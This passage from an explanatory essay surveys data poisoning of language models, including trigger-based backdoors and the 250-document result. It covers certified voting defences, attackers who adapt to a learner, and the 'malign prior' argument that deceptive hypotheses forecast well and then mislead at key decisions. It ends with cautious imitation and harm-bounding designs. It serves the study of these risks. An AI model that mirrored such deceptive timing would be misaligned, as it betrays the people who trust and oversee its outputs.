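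The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a text's presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model will memorise it. Memorising a text also does not mean that a model will present its claims as true, since a model can also complete a passage from a novel. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as evidence that so few documents can compromise a model's answers, but that experiment only showed that a trigger could make a model produce gibberish.

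Propaganda may face less competition in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. In such a language, there would be fewer independent accounts to counter any false claims from state media. The developers of TildeOpen responded to the Pravda network by filtering propaganda out of their Russian-language data. Such a filter depends on someone recognising the bad material, but the next defence doesn't require identifying any false documents.

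### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, protect a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, by limiting how many models each training example can reach:

1. A fixed rule assigns every example to one of $k$ parts, using only the example's own content.
2. The same training procedure, with any random choices fixed in advance, produces one model from each part.
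3. The $k$ models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Inserting or deleting an example changes one part and leaves the others exactly as they were. It can therefore change only one model and one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has $n_a$ votes, the runner-up has $n_b$, and the lead is $m = n_a - n_b$, then after $r$ changes the lead is at least

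$$(n_a - r) - (n_b + r) = m - 2r$$

The answer is safe as long as $r$ is less than $m/2$. If $r$ equals $m/2$, the vote may be tied, in which case the answer stays the same only if the tie-breaking rule favours the original leader.

Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. After 14 insertions or deletions in the training data, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, and the answer stands. A fifteenth could tie the vote at 25 each, so the certificate covers 14 such changes, or 15 if the tie rule favours the original answer. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because its new content may send it to a different part of the data. The same vote therefore withstands seven alterations.

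The operator can certify an answer without seeing the clean data. If an answer leads by 30 votes when the models are trained on a possibly poisoned dataset, then training on any dataset within 14 changes of it gives the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 14 changes. The certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct, because models trained on clean data can also be wrong.

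*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee applies to any fixed input, including one that contains a trigger. The attacker can still succeed if the trigger alone would fool models trained on clean data.

### The cost of a certificate

A certificate against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, or 500 with a favourable tie rule. Reaching that lead would take about 500 models if the vote were unanimous, and about 835 if a fifth of them voted for the runner-up. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment into 501 parts would give each model about 519 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the original had 13 billion.

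Voting is also harder to use for generating text than for choosing between a few classes. The models could vote on each token, but the certificate for a whole passage would be only as strong as the one for the token with the closest vote.

The calculation, however, assumes that one inserted document can corrupt a model, while 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An ensemble may therefore withstand many more poisoned documents than its certificate guarantees. How many more is uncertain, because a model trained on less text might need less poison, and an attacker who knew the assignment rule could concentrate documents in a few parts of the training data. The median of posteriors had the same weakness when the attacker knew the blocks.

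Early results varied widely between image collections. In 2020, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Certifying against more than 500 insertions requires over 1,000 models, so each model learned from fewer than 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Models can learn to recognise digits from so few examples, but they need more to classify photographs.

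Later methods use the same data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each small part of the data. An inserted example might then reach two models instead of one. If one of the two already votes for the runner-up, the attacker gains only one vote, in an ensemble that has more votes in total. Accounting for such cases gives stronger certificates for some inputs.

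There may be little left to gain from better voting. If a learner needs $n$ examples to perform well, a dataset of $N$ examples can train about $N/n$ models, so a unanimous vote withstands about $N/(2n)$ insertions. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, with the most data-efficient learner, these methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If the conjecture is true, large improvements must come from learners that need fewer examples. With a million examples, halving the number each model needs from 10,000 to 5,000 would raise the limit from about 50 insertions to about 100.

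### Why identical training data defeats the vote

Even a 50 to 0 vote among models trained on the same data does not certify that their answer resists poisoning, because a single inserted document reaches all of them. Using different random seeds does not solve the problem. Souly and colleagues trained three models with different seeds for each training configuration, and 250 poisoned documents reliably made them output gibberish when the trigger appeared, so a vote among the three would not have protected an operator.

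Models can also share only some of their data. If each document reaches at most $s$ models, one change can move $s$ votes and reduce the lead by $2s$. The answer is then safe for any number of changes below

$$\frac{m}{2s}$$

With a vote of 40 to 10, the certificate falls from 14 changes to two when $s = 5$, and to zero when $s = 15$. Models from different companies may share many documents if they were all trained on Common Crawl, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among models trained on separate data.

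The same limit applies when developers build separate models from one pretrained model, since poison in the original training data can affect every vote. Levine and Feizi accept a similar trade-off in a second version of their method, where every model learns from all the images but only one part of the labels. Sharing the images improves accuracy, but the certificate covers only changed labels.

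### Attackers who watch the learner

These certificates cover a limited number of changes to a fixed dataset, but some systems keep learning from their users' feedback. In such a system, a lead that withstands 250 insertions would last only 250 days against an attacker who adds one false example a day. An attacker can also watch how the system responds and choose each new example accordingly. If one false example changes the system's answers, honest users may give different feedback, which can spread the effect to parts of the data the attacker never touched.

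Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, note that attackers who react to the learner during training can be much more powerful than those who poison a dataset once. They develop a way to compute certified bounds on the harm such attackers can do, and use the bounds to design more robust learners. One motivation is the fine-tuning of language models on feedback from users who may be dishonest.

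For a very simple learner, such a bound can be worked out by hand. Suppose the learner tracks an average with the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\,x_t$$

where every observation $x_t$ lies between 0 and 1. As in Huber's mixture, each observation comes from the attacker with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the past, and otherwise from an honest source with average $\mu$. The next observation therefore has an expected value of at most $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon$, whatever has happened before. An estimate that starts at or below this level can never exceed it on average, however long the learner runs and however closely the attacker watches.

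The bound depends on the attacker's observations arriving at random. With $\eta = 0.04$, an attacker who submits 17 false reports in a row moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. Limiting how many reports the system accepts from one source in a short period would help, unless the attacker can spread the reports across many fake accounts.

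## Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead later

The poisoned language models in the previous section wrote normal text until a trigger phrase appeared. A hypothesis can follow the same pattern even if nobody has poisoned the data. It forecasts correctly, gains weight, and then gives a false forecast at an important moment. Researchers have mostly discussed this danger for an idealised learner that considers every computer program. Their arguments are informal, and some of the quantities in them cannot be calculated.

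### A prior over all programs

A learner that considers every program, like the uncomputable mixture described earlier, must decide how much prior weight to give each one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed favouring the short ones. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The learner's probability for a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

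$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The weights sum to at most one if no program is the beginning of another. This mixture is called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a translator between two languages is 100 bits long, switching from one to the other can change a program's weight by a factor of up to $2^{100}$. Different languages therefore give different universal priors, which favour different programs.

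### Christiano's argument

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that some of the most heavily weighted programs might contain intelligent beings who want to manipulate the learner. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. It has four premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole worlds. The universal prior penalises length but not running time, so such a program keeps its full weight however long it runs.
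2. Some of these worlds eventually contain reasoners with goals, because evolution can start from simple rules.
3. The reasoners could work out that someone in another world is using the universal prior to make decisions, and that their own program's output counts there as a forecast. By controlling the part of their world that the program reads out, they could choose the forecast.
4. They would have a motive to forecast correctly until a decision they cared about, and then to give whatever forecast would change it in their favour.

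If these programs together outweigh the honest ones, the reasoners control the learner's forecast at that moment.

To show how short such a program might be, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In the most favourable language, the rules take about 4 bytes. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading out one cell, and estimates the total at perhaps 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has found a pattern that produces intelligent life.

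Past accuracy cannot expose such a program. Suppose the true program $T$ and a deceptive program $D$ have both predicted every observation with certainty. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so their posterior odds still equal their prior odds:

$$\frac{w_D'}{w_T'} = 2^{\,\ell(T)-\ell(D)}$$

If the deceptive program is five bits longer than the true program, it has 1/32 of the true program's weight, however much data the learner has seen. If it is five bits shorter, it has 32 times the weight, and a learner considering only these two programs gives the deceptive forecast a probability of 97%.

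Xu argues that a deceptive program contains only the laws of a world, and that the reasoners who evolve there choose when to start lying. The program therefore doesn't need extra instructions to specify that moment, which would make it longer. Specifying one moment among a million observations, for example, takes about 20 bits.

### At most two large errors

The mixture bound from an earlier section still applies. Suppose the true program is deterministic, so it has no log loss, and its prior weight is $2^{-20}$. The learner's total log loss then can't exceed 20 bits. Each error in which the learner gave the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 or less adds at least 10 bits, so the learner can make at most two such errors, however long it runs.

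Deceptive programs can use up this whole allowance. Suppose group A starts with all but 1/1,024 of the weight, group B has all but 1/1,024 of the remainder, and the true program has the rest. When group A makes its first false forecast, the learner assigns the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024. Observing that outcome eliminates group A and leaves group B with nearly all the weight. Group B can then mislead the learner once in the same way, after which only the true program is left.

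Even two errors in a lifetime can do serious harm, because the bound counts all errors equally. Suppose a learner makes a million forecasts, of which 999,999 help someone choose lunch and one determines whether to open a dam during a storm. Reasoners who wanted to do harm would save their false forecast for the dam. The influence limiter had the same weakness, because it also counted all errors equally.

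A deceptive program can make some false forecasts without penalty. A learner that forecasts the results of ten possible actions and then takes one observes only that action's result, so it cannot check the other nine forecasts. A program could therefore steer the learner away from the best action by falsely predicting a bad result. A commenter raised this possibility in the discussion of Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

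It is also very optimistic to assume that the true program is only 20 bits long. Xu guesses that the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fits them would be at least that long. If the true program is eight million bits long, the bound allows 800,000 errors of this size. Most of them might be ordinary learning mistakes, but the bound does not guarantee that.

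### Which program is shorter?

To predict what a particular camera will record, the true program must specify both the laws of physics and which camera, on which planet, produces the data. The reasoners' program needs only the laws of their world and a way to read out its output, because the reasoners choose whose data to forecast.

Xu suggests that the reasoners would concentrate on learners whose version of the universal prior favours the reasoners' own world, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. This would give their program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, known as the anthropic update.

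In a made-up example, the laws of either world take 200 bits and specifying our camera takes another 300, so the true program has 500 bits. The reasoners must divide their effort among many possible cameras, which has the same effect as lengthening their program by 300 bits, but choosing likely targets reduces this to 265. If specifying the part of their world that they control takes 50 bits, their program has an effective length of 515 bits, and the true program has about 33,000 times its weight. If it takes only 20 bits, the effective length is 485 bits, and the reasoners' program has about 33,000 times the weight of the true one. A difference of 30 bits reverses which program has more weight, and nobody knows any of these lengths for our own world.

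Wyeth once rejected the argument but came to take it more seriously. He points out that the universal prior does not assume that the learner is part of the world it observes. The true program therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a machine on an inhabited planet and not, for example, from the inside of a star. Reasoners looking for decision makers can work out most of this themselves, so the program containing them needs fewer bits for it.

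He also lists several obstacles. The reasoners' world must be simple, produce life fairly early (because a late moment may take more bits to specify), and have enough computing power to run many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other worlds. Their hypothesis also loses some weight whenever the learner expects them to interfere and they don't. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

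### Could the reasoners find the output and the learner?

Cohen (2021), in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, objects that the reasoners could not tell how to affect their program's output. The program writes its output but never reads it, so the reasoners inside the simulated world cannot observe which events are being written down. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even reasoners who understood everything else about their world would face $3^{80}$ equally likely possibilities, so a guess would be right with probability $3^{-80}$, a penalty of about 127 bits.

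Christiano replied that they would not need to find the exact rule. They could put the same message in many places, such as the highest-energy events in their universe, and ignore any output rules they could not influence. The true program has a similar problem, because a camera on Earth is also awkward for a program to read out.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about motives. Cohen argued that if the reasoners believe their world keeps running only while its forecasts are accurate, giving a false forecast amounts to suicide, and most of them would oppose it. Christiano answered that a civilisation with only a 1% chance of trying to mislead would lose less than 7 bits of weight. Cohen objected that Christiano was repeatedly substituting random choice for the sensible pursuit of goals, and that each substitution makes the hypothesis less likely.

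In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asks how the reasoners could predict what the learner will do. They live inside a computable program, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses the uncomputable universal prior. They could simulate someone using a computable approximation, but if that approximation runs their own program, they would be simulating themselves. Such a simulation always lags behind, so their own program would produce the forecast they wanted to change before the simulation reached it.

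A commenter responded that manipulation does not require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. This shows that rough knowledge is sometimes enough, but a human expert has dealt with governments before, while the reasoners would have no contact with the learner.

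### Limits on computing time

Real learners cannot wait for a program to simulate billions of years of history. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. In Xu's description of this speed prior, a program's penalty includes the logarithm of its running time, so a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps has a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}/t$. Running for $10^{24}$ steps adds about 80 bits to the penalty. This could be enough to rule out reasoners who must first evolve, discover the laws of their world and simulate other worlds.

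The same penalty applies to a true program that simulates our universe in full. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a time limit would usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses. The learner would then have to rely on fast approximations, one of which might be a learning procedure with its own goals. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's related argument that a fast program can search for another program, such as a neural network, without favouring fast ones.

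Xu also considers choosing the version of the universal prior at random, for example by basing the programming language on precise historical data. Reasoners who could not predict the choice would lose much of the anthropic update. The approach would fail if they could simulate our history with little computation, or if different groups of reasoners cooperated so that each version favoured one of the groups.

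### The argument without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the argument does not depend on the universal prior. He imagines an honest machine that predicts the results of decisions. Humans ask it whether their president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having accepted its demands. The machine concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute, whose creators will show it an approving president only if it recommends accepting the demands. It therefore predicts approval for accepting them, although war would have turned out better in the real world.

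Matolcsi blames this mainly on asking for probabilities without considering how much each case matters. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for every real decision. The real case then has a probability of only 0.1%, so it hardly affects the forecast. But if the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one, weighting by importance gives it 99.9% of the total weight.

Critics in the comments doubt that a machine could work out what unknown simulators want. Matolcsi agrees that this step is speculative and thinks the problem probably won't matter in practice for some time. But a review posted below Xu's essay makes a similar case for taking the danger seriously in any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as what needs explaining, and can reason about which worlds might contain simulators. If the review is right, replacing the universal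 prior with a more practical one would not remove the danger.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

A learner can limit the damage from deceptive hypotheses without identifying them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a trusted demonstrator and asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. In each round, the learner follows three steps:

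1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, and keeps a model only if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, it lets the demonstrator choose, and updates the posterior on the demonstrator's choice.

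Suppose one remaining model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.1.

If the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action is never higher than the true probability. The learner therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. A deceptive model can only make the learner ask the demonstrator, whose answer then counts against that model.

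Ville's inequality shows how small $\alpha$ must be to guarantee that the true model is likely to stay in the set. If the true model has prior weight $w$, the probability that its posterior weight ever falls to $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. Any $\alpha$ up to $\delta w$ therefore keeps the true model in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and a 1% chance of failure, this guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of at most about one in 100 million.

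Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a failure. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They prove that the probability of the learner asking the demonstrator for help approaches zero on average. They also prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, there is a limit on how likely it can be when the learner takes over.

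They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The learner considers 531,441 models of the agent's choices, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 simulated runs with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the learner queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, for roughly 4% of the requests, and no client left.

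The worst case requires many more questions. If every model is deterministic, each question eliminates at least one wrong model whose prior weight is at least $\alpha w$. The weights sum to one, so the learner asks at most $1/(\alpha w)$ questions. When $\alpha$ and $w$ are both $2^{-20}$, that limit is about a trillion. The demonstrator must also remain available and honest, because an attacker who controlled the answers could teach the learner to imitate someone else.

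### Judging danger by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues applied a similar idea to deciding whether an action is too dangerous to allow, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* If $H_\alpha$ is the set of hypotheses kept by the same kind of rule, the learner estimates the danger of action $a$ from whichever member of the set gives the highest probability of harm:

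$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm} \mid a) \;\le\; \max_{h \in H_\alpha} P_h(\text{harm} \mid a)$$

This holds whenever the set contains the true hypothesis, because the maximum is then at least the true probability. By the same use of Ville's inequality, if $\alpha \le \delta w$, the bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose the true hypothesis has one millionth of the posterior weight and predicts that an action will certainly cause harm, while all the others predict no harm. The ordinary posterior average gives a 0.0001% chance of harm, but the cautious rule gives 100% and forbids the action.

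The rule may also forbid harmless actions. Suppose an operation is always safe under the true hypothesis, and a rival hypothesis fits the past equally well but predicts disaster the next time someone performs the operation. If the rival takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the true hypothesis's weight, which is enough to keep it in the set when $\alpha$ is one in 100 million. The learner refuses to perform the operation, so it never makes the observation that would eliminate the rival. Deceptive hypotheses could block useful actions this way, but they could not get a dangerous one approved while the true hypothesis remained in the set.

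Both defences assume that the true hypothesis has some prior weight and that the designer can set $\alpha$ below it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to estimate this weight. If the true hypothesis takes a megabyte to describe, its weight under the universal prior is about $2^{-8{,}000{,}000}$. With $\alpha$ that small, the set would include a vast number of programs that fit the past but disagree about the future, so one learner would keep asking for help and the other would forbid almost everything. If $\alpha$ is larger, the true hypothesis may drop out of the set, and the learner could then act on a false forecast shared by all the remaining hypotheses.
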